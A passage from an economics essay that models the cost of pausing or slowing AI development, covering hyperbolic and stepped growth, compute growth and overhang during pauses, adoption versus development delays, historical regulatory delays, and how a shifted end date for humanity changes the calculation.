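The other way to get a finite answer is to cap output. Suppose output follows the same hyperbola until it reaches K, 1,000 times today's level, and then stays there. The original path reaches this cap 12 days before t*. At that moment the delayed economy produces about 32 times today's output, so the gap is about 968 times today's level.

The undiscounted cost of a one-year delay is D × (K − y0), or 999 years of today's output, the same as for any path that settles at this ceiling. About 89% of the cost falls in the year after the original path reaches the ceiling. At a 3% discount rate, the cost is about 365 years of today's output, less than 1% more than if output had jumped from 1 to 1,000 on the same date.

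A logistic path with the same rise and a steepness of 0.4 has the same undiscounted total of 999, but its largest gap is only about 100. The loss is spread over many years instead of concentrated in one.

In the next table, only the ceiling differs from the example. Output losses are in years of today's output. Welfare losses are per person, in Jones's units, without discounting.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's output | Year the original path reaches it | Output lost | Output lost, discounted at 3% | Welfare lost, γ = 1 | Welfare lost, γ = 2 |
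|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0 | 9 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 33.27 | 499 | 183 | 6.2 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 33.30 | 999 | 365 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.33 | 999,999 | 362,000 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Raising the ceiling from 500 to a million multiplies the output loss by about 2,000 but delays reaching the ceiling by only 24 days. Two forecasters who disagreed that much about the ceiling would see the same growth until less than a month before t*. Because the delay is so short, discounting offsets almost none of the extra loss, whereas on a logistic path a higher ceiling came with a later midpoint and discounting offset a little of it.

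Other assumptions also matter, but much less than the ceiling. If ε were 0.5 instead of 1, with growth today still at 3%, the singularity would be 67 years away, and the discounted cost with a ceiling of 1,000 would fall from 365 to about 152.

The cost is infinite because D × (K − y0) grows without limit as K does. A hyperbolic forecast therefore needs a ceiling on output before it can give the cost of a delay in money terms. No economy can produce infinite output, so nobody could suffer an infinite loss. The welfare columns are less sensitive to the ceiling. If γ is 2, raising the ceiling from ten to a million increases the loss by only about a tenth, so someone who accepts that utility function hardly needs to know how high the ceiling is.

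### Growth in steps

The singularity also depends on the hyperbolic equation's assumption that every increase in output speeds up growth instantly. In a discrete-time version, which updates output at fixed intervals, output remains finite at every date, however strong the feedback, because each step adds a finite amount and only a finite number of steps fit before any date.

Suppose the economy in the example updates once a year, so that each year's growth depends on output at the start of that year:

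output next year = output + 0.03 × output²

| Year | Output, continuous growth | Output, yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 33 | 100 | 12 |
| 36 | none | 45 |
| 39 | none | 6,085 |
| 40 | none | 1.1 million |

The stepped economy passes the date of the singularity with only 12 times today's output. Bellina and colleagues show the same thing with a list of major events in the history of life and technology. Their continuous model has a singularity in about 2058. Their discrete version puts the next two events in 2045 and 2065, so it continues past 2058, although they call the 2065 prediction speculative.

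Even when the economy grows in steps, the cost of a delay is finite only if output has a ceiling. The growth rate still rises with output, so without a ceiling it eventually exceeds any fixed discount rate, and the discounted losses add up to infinity over an endless future. The delayed economy's share of original output still tends to zero, and in year 40 an economy one year behind produces about 0.5% of original output. With a ceiling of 1,000, the discounted cost is about 312 in the stepped economy, compared with 365 under continuous growth.

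Real economies update more often than once a year, and shorter steps would bring the stepped path closer to the hyperbola. For AI, Ord argues that the crucial quantity is the "generation time", which is how long one round of improvements takes to produce the next. A singularity is possible only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

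Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI systems double the speed of computers in two years, and the faster computers let them finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each round of improvement took at least a month, at most 48 rounds would fit, and there would be no singularity however much each round achieved.

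Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might redesign the software around it in seconds, but better training methods take months to develop, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. The fastest of these improvement loops covers only a small part of the work, so it would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

He finds it plausible that AI capability would grow exponentially at human speed, accelerate as machines took over the research, grow exponentially at a much faster rate once generation times reached their minimum, and finally level off. If output followed the same course, the percentage gap from a delay would widen during the acceleration, hold steady during the fast exponential phase and close as output levelled off. If output doubled every month during the fast exponential phase, a one-year delay would leave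 it at 1/4,096 of its level without the delay.

### What the infinity shows

Solow warned against taking the date in his calculation literally. He treated the infinite output as evidence of a fault in the theory he was criticising, which could produce steady growth only if ε was exactly zero. If ε was even slightly above zero, output became infinite, and ε would have to be undetectably small to postpone that by a million years. His argument is a good reason to distrust a forecast that depends on an exact value of ε, but it does not rule out a long period of accelerating growth.

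Singularities still appear in current models, including the simulation by Davidson and colleagues described earlier. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that output and data in its model both reach infinity by a finite date if the savings rate stays above some minimum. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He defends using these models by arguing that a hyperbola can fit well over a limited period. Growth is so fast near the singularity that even a short period can cover a very large range of output.

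How much of the gap to believe depends on which of these views is right. In the first table, one year before t*, the delayed economy produces half as much as the original, which by then produces 33 times today's output. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's output, a hyperbola might well be accurate up to that level. The 50% gap would then be a sound prediction, even though the infinite gap a year later would not. If the ceiling is 10 times today's output, the formula stops applying before the gap reaches 50%.

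Data from the early years cannot show where the formula stops applying. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for an explosion in AI research as checking whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs used to improve them. Ord objects that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity, since the strength of the feedback could change later. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, output would still be finite on any given date, even though the early figures might look like the start of a hyperbola.

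The estimated date, t*, is also unreliable. Bellina and colleagues get 2048 from world output and 2084 from population, while one of their lists of historical events gives 2016. They note that someone using the population data available to Charlemagne would have expected a singularity in 300 years, and someone in Napoleon's time would have expected one in 30. They also argue that the date gives practically no information about when growth will slow, because their models leave out the resource limits that would slow it. The ceiling therefore has to be estimated from separate evidence about those limits, not from t*.

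## When a pause or slowdown produces a pure shift

The calculations so far assume a pure shift. Whether a real pause produces one depends on what keeps growing while development is slowed and what happens when normal work resumes.

### The slower clock

Let x be the level of progress, which could be output itself or the technology behind it. Suppose that progress follows:

dx/dt = s(t) × F(x)

F(x) is the normal pace of progress at level x. The speed s(t) is 1 in normal times, 0.5 when development runs at half speed and 0 during a complete stop. A slowdown then has the same effect as running the original path on a slower clock:

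clock time = ∫ s dt, from the start of the slowdown to time t

At half speed, the clock advances six months in a year, and x reaches the level that the original path reached after six months. The clock advances at rate s and the original path rises by F(x) per unit of clock time, so x rises at s × F(x), which matches the equation.

When normal speed returns, the clock stops losing time but does not regain what it has lost. The slowed path then trails the original by:

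D = ∫ (1 − s) dt, over the whole slowdown

Two years at half speed, a complete stop for one year, and four years at three-quarters speed all give D = 1. They differ only in the losses before the full delay has built up. In the invented economy that adds 10 a year, a one-year stop loses 15 over the first two years, while half speed loses 10. After that, the gap is 10 a year in both cases.

The result covers exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth, since in all three the pace depends only on the level reached. It also holds if x is a set of quantities, such as software, chips and skills. But it holds only if the law of growth does not depend on the calendar date, everything that drives growth slows by the same factor, and the slowdown ends.

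### Chips that keep arriving

A pause in AI research would probably not stop the growth of computing power. That growth would break the condition that everything slows together. It would also make the pace of research depend on the calendar date, because the same researchers could work faster next year, with more computing power, than this year.

The economist Li Gan has worked out how much difference this makes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a "takeoff" from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project puts its length at 18 months without a pause. Translated into the notation used here, the model is:

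dx/dt = F(x) × √C(t)

C(t) is the computing power that a lab uses to make its AI more capable. It doubles every six months, so after a year it has quadrupled, and research at any given level of x runs twice as fast.

The whole takeoff needs 31.7 months of research at the lab's starting speed. Since the speed keeps rising, a lab that begins immediately finishes in 18 months. A lab that waits a year begins at twice that starting speed and needs 11.2 months, so it finishes 5.2 months later than if it had begun immediately.

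| Month in which the original path reaches a milestone | Month after a one-year pause at the start | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 |
| 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 |

No single value of D describes this path. The relevant delay would be close to a year if most of the economic benefit came from AI systems early in the takeoff, and about five months if it came from the systems at the end.

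Longer pauses make the restart more abrupt. After a five-year pause, Gan's formula gives a takeoff that lasts less than one month. The takeoff still ends 43 months later than it would have without the pause, because faster research can save at most the 18 months that the takeoff would have taken.

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 5.2-month figure depends heavily on what happens to computing power, as the next table shows for the same one-year pause. In every row, the takeoff would last 18 months without a pause.

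| Computing power | Delay at the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months throughout | 5.2 months |
| Doubles every 12 months throughout | 7.6 months |
| Doubles every 24 months throughout | 9.4 months |
| Stands still during the pause, then doubles every 6 months | 12 months |
| Halves during the pause, then doubles every 6 months | 16.1 months |

The first row is plausible for a short pause, because companies order chips and buildings years ahead. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Meta's Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. Much of the hardware due during a one-year pause would therefore already be on order when the pause began.

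The first row is much less plausible over several years. Computing power for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, partly because developers spent more each year. They might stop increasing their spending if they could not train better models, and the resulting shortage of computing power would appear some years later, perhaps after the pause had ended.

A lab could also choose to produce an exact shift. In Gan's model, a lab that normally gives half of its computing power to capability research could restart after a year's pause with only one-eighth. Its total computing power would have quadrupled by then, so one-eighth would be the same amount it would have used a year earlier, and every milestone would arrive exactly 12 months late. A rule capping the absolute amount of computing power for research could have the same effect if the cap rose along the original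 schedule, a year late.

Even then, capability follows a pure shift but output does not. The lab has spare chips, which it can use to serve customers. If safety research keeps its usual 5% of computing power, customers get 82.5% of the total. At the same stage of the original path, they got 45% of a total one quarter the size. Gan values services in proportion to the square root of computing power, so they are worth 2.7 times as much as they were at that stage. Customers therefore lose less from the year's delay than they would from a pure shift of output.

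Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that agree to halt. At the start of the halt, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, with the same gap in capability, it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader has less time to detect the work and respond. Under Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the agreement is sustainable for about 19 months.

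### Overhang and lost momentum

In AI policy, an overhang is a build-up of inputs during a pause that allows faster progress once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. In one, a lab catches up with an underlying curve of progress as soon as the pause ends. In the other, the lab resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays progress by one year. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the truth is somewhere between the two, though nobody knows where.

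The clock formula covers both if s can rise above 1. Suppose that after a one-year stop, progress runs at 1.5 times its normal speed for a year. The lab regains half a year, so the lasting shift is six months. Two years at that speed would remove the shift. The gap between the paths would then close, even if growth were exponential, but the output lost in the meantime would not be recovered.

Progress can also stay slower than normal for a time after a pause. AI Impacts lists several ways AI progress speeds up further progress, including revenue, investment, better research tools, access to talented staff and data from users. A pause interrupts all of them. If a one-year stop drove away researchers and investors, and progress then ran at 80% of its normal speed for another year, D would be 1.2 years.

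A lab will also probably do better at a training run ten times larger than any before it if it has already learned from intermediate sizes, which is why AI Impacts finds full catch-up unrealistic. Gan's model is weak here because it lets a lab use any amount of accumulated computing power immediately, with only the diminishing returns that the square root implies. Lost experience would push the delay above 5.2 months, though neither source gives evidence of how far.

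Labs also have less opportunity to make a sudden jump if a ceiling on training rises gradually than if it expires all at once. Some policies create little overhang. AI Impacts gives the examples of raising the cost of computing power and slowing the spread of ideas.

Fast progress after a pause reduces the economic loss but may be more dangerous. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* warns that safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, but adds that nobody knows whether growth after a pause would be extremely rapid. In Gan's scenario, the faster restart lowers risk because the world spends less time with each dangerous model before the takeoff ends. A one-year pause at the start therefore reduces the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. This result assumes that the danger ends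 when the takeoff does and that each step forward is no more dangerous when taken quickly. Gan acknowledges that catching up could increase the risk if hazard rose more than in proportion to speed.

### Slowdowns that do not end

If speed stays at s permanently, the lag after t years is (1 − s) × t, which grows without limit. The slowdown then stretches the timeline, and no fixed value of D can describe it.

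A lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power could have this effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute and the quality of algorithms, and developers improve algorithms by using computing power for experiments. Both the time horizon and computing power grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Under this model, halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

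Under OpenAI's projections of its own spending, the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. One estimate based on these projections is that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. A pure shift would delay both milestones equally. The second delay is longer because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it happens at the slower speed.

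To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms barely change with size. The time horizon rose with training compute along similar lines in both families, as the model predicts. They do not consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains shrink slightly at the largest sizes. The dates are also based on a trend of time horizons doubling every seven months, but METR's later investigation of Anthropic suggests that progress has since sped up.

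The forecast excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms without needing more computing power. If that happened, slower growth in computing power would have much less effect than the model implies.

The same slowdown would produce a shift if it were temporary. If computing power grew at half its usual rate for two years and then returned to the old rate, it would be one year behind, and so would the time horizon. Accumulated chips shorten the delay in Gan's scenario, but they would not exist here because the slowdown applies to the chips themselves. A ban on large training runs is therefore likely to cause a shorter shift than an equally long halt in the growth of computing power.

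### Delaying development and delaying adoption

A government could let companies keep improving AI while preventing people from using it. When the restriction ended, users would get the latest version. They would have lost years of use, but the technology would be as advanced as it would have been without the restriction.

Suppose a technology yields 100 a year today and improves at rate g. If people use it from now on, its present value is 100/(r − g), which is 10,000 with r at 3% and g at 2%. The share of this value lost through a delay of D years depends on what stops:

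loss if only adoption waits = 1 − e^(−(r − g)D)

loss if development waits too = 1 − e^(−rD)

Delaying only adoption by one year loses about 1.0%, or about 100 in money, which is the value of one year of use. Delaying development as well raises the loss to about 3.0%, or about 296. The extra 196 comes from using a technology that is 2% worse in every later year than it would have been.

This distinction explains a surprising claim in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model an economy that can replace an old technology with one that improves faster but might turn out to be very harmful. If the harm exceeds what the technology produces, they find that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage. The other is that when growth is faster, "short delays in adoption are not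 very consequential for discounted utility."

Krier, by contrast, argued against a pause on the grounds that faster growth makes a lost year a greater loss. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology improves over time whether or not anyone uses it. Each year, the logarithm of its quality relative to the old technology grows by the difference between the two technologies' growth rates. In their model, delaying adoption therefore does not delay the technology's improvement.

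The table applies the formulas above to their discount rate of 4% and their two growth rates for the new technology, 2.6% and 3.8%. Values are in years of the technology's initial output and leave out the risk of harm.

| | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Value if people use it immediately | 71 | 500 |
| Lost by delaying adoption for a year | 1.0 (1.4%) | 1.0 (0.2%) |
| Lost by delaying development for a year | 2.8 (3.9%) | 19.6 (3.9%) |

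Faster growth makes the loss from a delay in adoption a smaller share of the total only because the total becomes so large. The amount lost hardly changes. If development stops too, the share lost is the same at both growth rates, and the amount lost is seven times as large at the higher one. The claim therefore holds for a delay in adoption but not for a pause in research. The same limit applies to the finding that full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. It supports using AI cautiously but is little help in deciding how long to pause AI development.

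In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, waiting costs even less than the table suggests, because people can keep using the old technology, which starts out equally good. Delaying adoption for the first year costs less than 1% of a year's output. Acemoglu and Lensman also require the discount rate to exceed the growth rate, so the example cannot cover growth of 20% a year.

The loss from a real restriction on use would probably fall between the results of the two formulas. Developers pay for research partly out of revenue and learn from how people use their systems, so banning use would slow development as well. The more developers depended on their customers, the closer the loss would be to that of a pure shift.

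### Early and late pauses

The clock also gives the cost of a slowdown that starts at any point on a path with a ceiling. Keynes's argument about bliss applies to each lost moment, so without discounting:

cost = ∫ (1 − s) × (K − y) dt, where y is output on the slowed path

For a complete stop, this becomes D × (K − output at the pause). A later pause causes a smaller loss because output is closer to the ceiling. In the logistic example, where AI raises output from 100 to 1,000, the loss from a one-year pause falls as follows.

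| Pause begins in year | Output at the pause | Cost, undiscounted | Present value today at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 491 |
| 15 | 207 | 793 | 418 |
| 20 | 550 | 450 | 220 |
| 25 | 893 | 107 | 46 |

Discounting does not reverse the order on any path that keeps rising, because an economy that pauses later is ahead of one that paused earlier until the later pause ends, and then the two are level.

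The benefits of a pause also depend on when it happens. AI Impacts argues that time is more valuable to safety researchers late in development, when they have more powerful models to study and a clearer view of the problem. In Gan's main scenario, time is more valuable early, because early safety research protects the world from every later model and waiting is less dangerous while models are still weak. From about month 16 of the takeoff, a month's pause increases the total risk. Moving research computing power into safety work during the pause delays that point by less than a month.

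The disagreement is about how well early research carries over to later models. Gan finds that if safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and researchers lose half of their early knowledge, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves from the start to month 9.2. A late pause loses less output, but it may come after most of the chances to use what researchers learn from it.

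### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the pause lasted two weeks and applied to training intended to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

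The two-week halt (0.038 years) ended, but it did not slow everything together, because rival companies and other research could continue, as they could during Anthropic's six-week delay. If the halted training had accounted for a fifth of the world's AI progress, which is probably too high, the shift in AI progress would have been under three days. Any catching up afterwards would have shortened it further.

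In September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause. According to the Associated Press, the pause covered training of the company's latest models, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Because the pause had no end date, nobody could calculate D when it began.

A pause across the whole industry would still leave much of the work on AI untouched. In a forum post on 1 September, Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagined a halt to the development of frontier models after the release of weights for something as capable as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra. People could still:

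- fine-tune the models, with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year
- improve the harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions)
- improve the interfaces through which other programs use the models
- reorganise companies and their workflows around AI
- run the models more efficiently in data centres.

Guthmann asked how much such a halt would slow the growth of GDP and AI capabilities over one year, five years or longer, but gave no estimate. The two effects could be very different, because most of the list concerns making better use of existing models.

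Gan's square-root rule gives a rough estimate of the shift in capabilities. With a hundredth of the computing power, research runs at a tenth of its normal speed, so a one-year pause would give a shift of 0.9 years before allowing for growth in computing power. This estimate may overstate progress during the pause because it treats fine-tuning as equivalent to other research, but it also leaves out better harnesses, which can make a model more capable.

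A pause might not reduce output at first. If Gan's lab stopped all research for the first year of the takeoff and used every chip to serve customers, they would initially receive services worth 49% more than on the original path. By the end of the year, better models on the original path would have narrowed that lead to 6%. Six months after research resumed, services would be worth 59% less than on the original path, and the gap would close only when the delayed takeoff finished.

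Slow adoption would postpone the loss further. If businesses need two years to adopt a new model, a one-year pause in training has no effect on output for two years, and the economy then falls a year behind. At a discount rate of 3%, the two-year delay lowers the present value of the loss by only 6%. Economic data from the pause could look normal while most of the loss was still to come.

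## What past delays show

Regulators and wars have delayed many technologies, and economists have estimated the cost of some of those delays. Most of these economists assumed a time shift, which gives the right cost only if the technology arrives late and nothing else about its progress changes. Testing this assumption requires comparing progress before and after a real interruption, and few people have tried.

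### Estimates that assume a shift

| Delay | What moves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones in the United States, 7 to 10 years | The market of 1994, placed in 1983 | Competition between two networks, and people's demand at a given price |
| The Green Revolution, 10 years | The contribution of new crop varieties to yields | All other sources of growth, world prices and trade |
| Engineered crops in Africa, 1 or 10 years | The start of an S-shaped adoption curve | The yield gain, the speed of adoption and its ceiling |

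Mobile phone technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not decide who should provide it. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what the delay cost consumers. He measured their gain from a service as what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. Using prices and subscriptions in the 30 largest metropolitan areas, he estimated that the gain from mobile phones was $49.8 billion a year by 1994. A more cautious method, which treats demand as a straight line, gave $24.2 billion.

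Hausman then asked what consumers would have gained in 1983 if the service had already existed for ten years. At 1994 prices and popularity, the gain is again $49.8 billion for that one year. It falls to $33.5 billion if prices are 50% higher, and to $16.7 billion if demand is also halved. He estimated that the whole delay cost close to $100 billion.

Only the $49.8 billion figure is based on a pure shift. The lower figures account for the expensive chips an earlier network would have needed, since an earlier FCC decision would not have made microprocessors improve sooner. Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist who commented on the paper, thought that 50% might be far too low, because a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. He also pointed out that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given the airwaves to a single operator, so an earlier start might have produced a monopoly,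 changing the outcome as well as the timing.

Hausman's total covers only what consumers lost before the launch. Under a pure shift they would have kept losing afterwards, because a network launched in 1983 would have trailed one launched in 1973 until the market stopped growing. Even if growth had stopped at the 1994 level, worth $49.8 billion a year to consumers, a ten-year shift would have cost them about $500 billion without discounting. Cheaper chips would have reduced this loss by helping the late network catch up, but by how much depends on how far it lagged after 1983, which Hausman did not measure.

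The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding varieties of rice, wheat and other crops through developing countries from the mid-1960s. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) compared each crop's yields before and after international research centres released its first high-yielding variety. For cereals, a release raised annual yield growth by 1.3 percentage points. To find the effect on income, they then compared countries whose traditional crops benefited early with countries whose crops benefited late or little.

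In the model of a ten-year delay, the new crop varieties contribute in 2010 what they actually contributed in 2000. Income per person in the developing world is then 17% lower in 2010, at $6,306 instead of $7,580. The output lost by 2010 adds up to $83 trillion, about a year of world GDP. The delayed world also has 223 million more people, because the higher yields that reduced births came later.

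Income per person grew by 3.0% a year over the period, so a 17% loss equals a lag of about six years. The lag is shorter than the delay because the rest of the economy kept developing, just as it would if AI's contribution to growth stopped temporarily. Total output lags by about three years because the larger population offsets part of the loss.

The loss is also permanent in the statistical model. After a release, yields grow by the same extra percentage every year, so a crop that starts late never catches up. A ten-year delay leaves a cereal's yields about 12% lower in every later year, before accounting for changes in how farmers use land and labour. If the gains had levelled off, the gap would eventually have closed, but Gollin and colleagues report that adoption was still speeding up in the 2000s.

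In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017) studied genetically engineered bananas in Uganda, maize in Kenya, and cowpeas in Benin, Niger and Nigeria. In their model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve that reaches a ceiling of 40% after 20 years, and a delay in approval shifts the whole curve later. They discount at 4% a year.

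An unapproved crop produces no benefit, so y0 is zero and the general formula reduces to (1 − e^(−rD)) × Y. Immediate government approval of the cowpea in Nigeria would be worth about $710 million to farmers and consumers. The formula gives a loss of $28 million for a one-year delay and $234 million for a ten-year delay. Wesseler and colleagues report $28 million and $235 million, so a delay in their model is a pure time shift.

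Estimates of the harm to health are much less certain than the calculation of the time shift. A one-year delay to the Ugandan bananas costs $52 million in ordinary economic benefits. Stunted growth among children adds $5 million or $45 million to that loss, depending on how strongly extra food reduces stunting. For Nigeria, the estimated deaths from a one-year delay range from 100 to 3,000.

Wesseler and colleagues expected the cowpeas to reach farmers by 2017, but Nigeria didn't allow them to be grown until 2019, according to *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*. Under the formula, the two-year delay cost about $55 million. That may be too low, since *Genetically modified crops in Africa* puts the yield gain at about 20%, compared with 12.5% in the model.

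### Delays that change what people invent

In a pure shift, the same inventions arrive, only later. Ariel Pakes, another economist who commented on Hausman's paper, noted that a delay can also make future inventions look less profitable, so firms never develop them. Hausman's method cannot detect this loss because it values only services that eventually reached the market.

Two studies of American telephone regulation looked directly for services that firms would have introduced without it. *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (2002) used a period when the FCC temporarily relaxed its rules. During that period, firms created 60% to 99% more services than a statistical model predicted they would have under the strict rules. Over the whole study period, firms would have introduced 62% more services without the regulation.

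*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* found a larger effect in Indiana. When the state relaxed its rules, new services appeared three times as fast and the expected wait for approval fell almost to zero.

So the strict rules reduced the flow of new services and also delayed finished ones. The lag keeps growing while such rules last, so they stretch the timeline rather than shift it by a fixed amount. The size of the effect is less certain, because a count gives a trivial service the same weight as an important one. Firms may also have rushed services out while the rules were relaxed, which would exaggerate the difference.

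### Measuring the lag over time

A record of progress before and after an interruption can show directly whether a shift occurred. For each level reached afterwards, the lag is the date it was actually reached minus the date at which a trend fitted to the earlier years would have reached it.

If the lag stays constant once progress resumes, the interruption caused a pure shift. If the lag shrinks, the technology is catching up, and if it grows, the interruption caused a stretch.

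The land speed record is a useful case because an outside event, the Second World War, interrupted it. A survey of overhangs in other technologies, cited earlier, examined several hundred graphs and found no closer example. Between 1927 and 1939 the record rose from 204 to 370 miles per hour, an average of 13.8 a year. The table extends that trend past 1939 and shows how far later records lagged behind it.

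| Year | Record, miles per hour | Year the pre-war trend reaches that speed | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 370 | 1939 | 0 |
| 1947 | 394 | 1941 | 6 |
| 1963 | 407 | 1942 | 21 |
| 1965 | 601 | 1956 | 9 |
| 1970 | 622 | 1957 | 13 |
| 1983 | 633 | 1958 | 25 |
| 1997 | 763 | 1967 | 30 |

While nobody was setting records, engineers were developing jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. By 1965 the lag had fallen from 21 years to 9, but progress then slowed again, and by 1997 the lag was longer than ever. A chart that ended in 1965 would show only the recovery of more than half of the lost time, which would look like the effect of an overhang.

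The war explains only part of this. John Cobb set a new record in 1947, so racing had resumed by then, but nobody broke his record for the next 16 years. Money was also short, since a land speed record has little military or commercial value.

The answer also depends on which trend is assumed. Growth of 5% a year fits the speeds of 1927 and 1939 just as well as a straight line does. Against that curve, the jets shortened the lag only to 16 years, and it grew to 43 years by 1997. The straight line implies a 1997 record of about 1,170 miles per hour, and the curve about 6,600. Neither speed is believable for a car, so progress would probably have slowed even without the war. Much of the later lag may therefore come from a bad extrapolation.

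### Why clear overhangs are hard to find

The survey's other candidates fit less well. The capacity of optical cables stalled because the next generation of cables needed three improvements at once, and it later returned to its trend. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved on to another. Technical pauses like these are weak evidence of what happens when a government stops a technology that could still advance.

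The United States did stop legal alcohol production, from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved at home and producers abroad kept working. A sudden fall in costs afterwards would have been evidence of an overhang. The survey found no cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had become much cheaper.

A reader of the survey proposed warships as an example, since a treaty limited battleships between the world wars and the United States then built warships very quickly. The survey's author found a possible overhang in figures for the American navy, but concluded that the data were not accurate to within a factor of two. Wartime demand alone could also explain the building boom.

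Examples are scarce partly because governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in 1975 replaced the general halt with strict guidelines. Skilled workers who leave a field during a ban may also take longer to return than investors do.

Another reason is that a pause can also slow progress in a technology's inputs. A long pause in AI, for example, might slow the growth of computing power. This didn't happen with jet engines, because racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for them.

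The survey concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more probably resume at its old rate or a slower one than speed up until it caught up with its earlier trend. That is a reasonable starting guess, but the evidence is thin. Very few technologies have gone through an externally imposed pause that then clearly ended, which partly explains the lack of overhangs.

### How far the cases apply to AI

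The African crops are a good model for an AI product that is finished and awaiting approval, such as a system for diagnosing disease. In both cases, the benefits follow an adoption curve, a regulator decides when adoption can start, and the main uncertainties are the size of the benefit and the speed of adoption. A pause in training new models is more like the case of the telephone services that firms never created, because nobody knows which products the pause would postpone and which it would prevent.

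All these cases concern single technologies in economies that kept growing. Even for the Green Revolution, which Gollin and colleagues rank among the most important economic events of the twentieth century, the resulting lag was shorter than the delay. That might not be true of AI if it came to drive most growth. AI also already helps to build its successors, unlike improved wheat. The historical cases therefore cannot show what a delay does when progress in a technology contributes to its own further progress.

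Measuring the lag after an AI pause would be hard because the trend itself changes. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. If a one-year pause had begun then and progress had resumed at the new pace, the lag measured against the old trend would have fallen from one year to zero within a year of restarting. But without the pause, progress would have followed the new pace from the start, so the true lag would have stayed at one year.

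Comparing a place that paused with one that did not avoids this problem. Scandinavia and Japan had mobile phones while Americans were still waiting for them, and South African farmers were growing engineered maize years before Kenya banned it. Researchers could similarly compare an AI company that paused with its rivals, but a worldwide pause would leave no one who had continued as before.

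## How the end of the path changes the cost

The growth paths so far have gone on forever, but humanity's future will presumably end. Ord argues in his essay on advancing progress that the value of shifting a path depends on whether its end shifts too. If all years count equally, a delay that postpones the end by the same amount is a gain.

As in Ord's work, y(t) now stands for value per year instead of output.

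### Fixed ends and moving ends

Ord proves this by dividing the area under the curve into pieces. A is the value of the next D years, and B is the value of everything from then until the end. C is the value that the D years after the end would have had if humanity had survived through them. The original future is worth A + B. Bringing the path forward by D years skips A. If the end date stays the same, the future is then worth B + C. If the end also comes D years sooner, the future is worth only B.

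A delay adds D years at today's level to the start of the path, and these are worth D × y0. Let T be the date on which the original path ends. If that date is fixed, there is no longer time for the last D years of the original path:

cost with a fixed end ≈ D × (y(T) − y0)

If the end moves to T + D, humanity lives through the whole of the original path and the extra D years as well:

cost with a moving end = −D × y0

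The minus sign means the delay is a gain. For example, suppose value follows the earlier logistic path, rising from 100 to 1,000 a year with its midpoint in year 20, and the original path ends in year 100.

| Path | Ends in year | Total value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 82,000 | |
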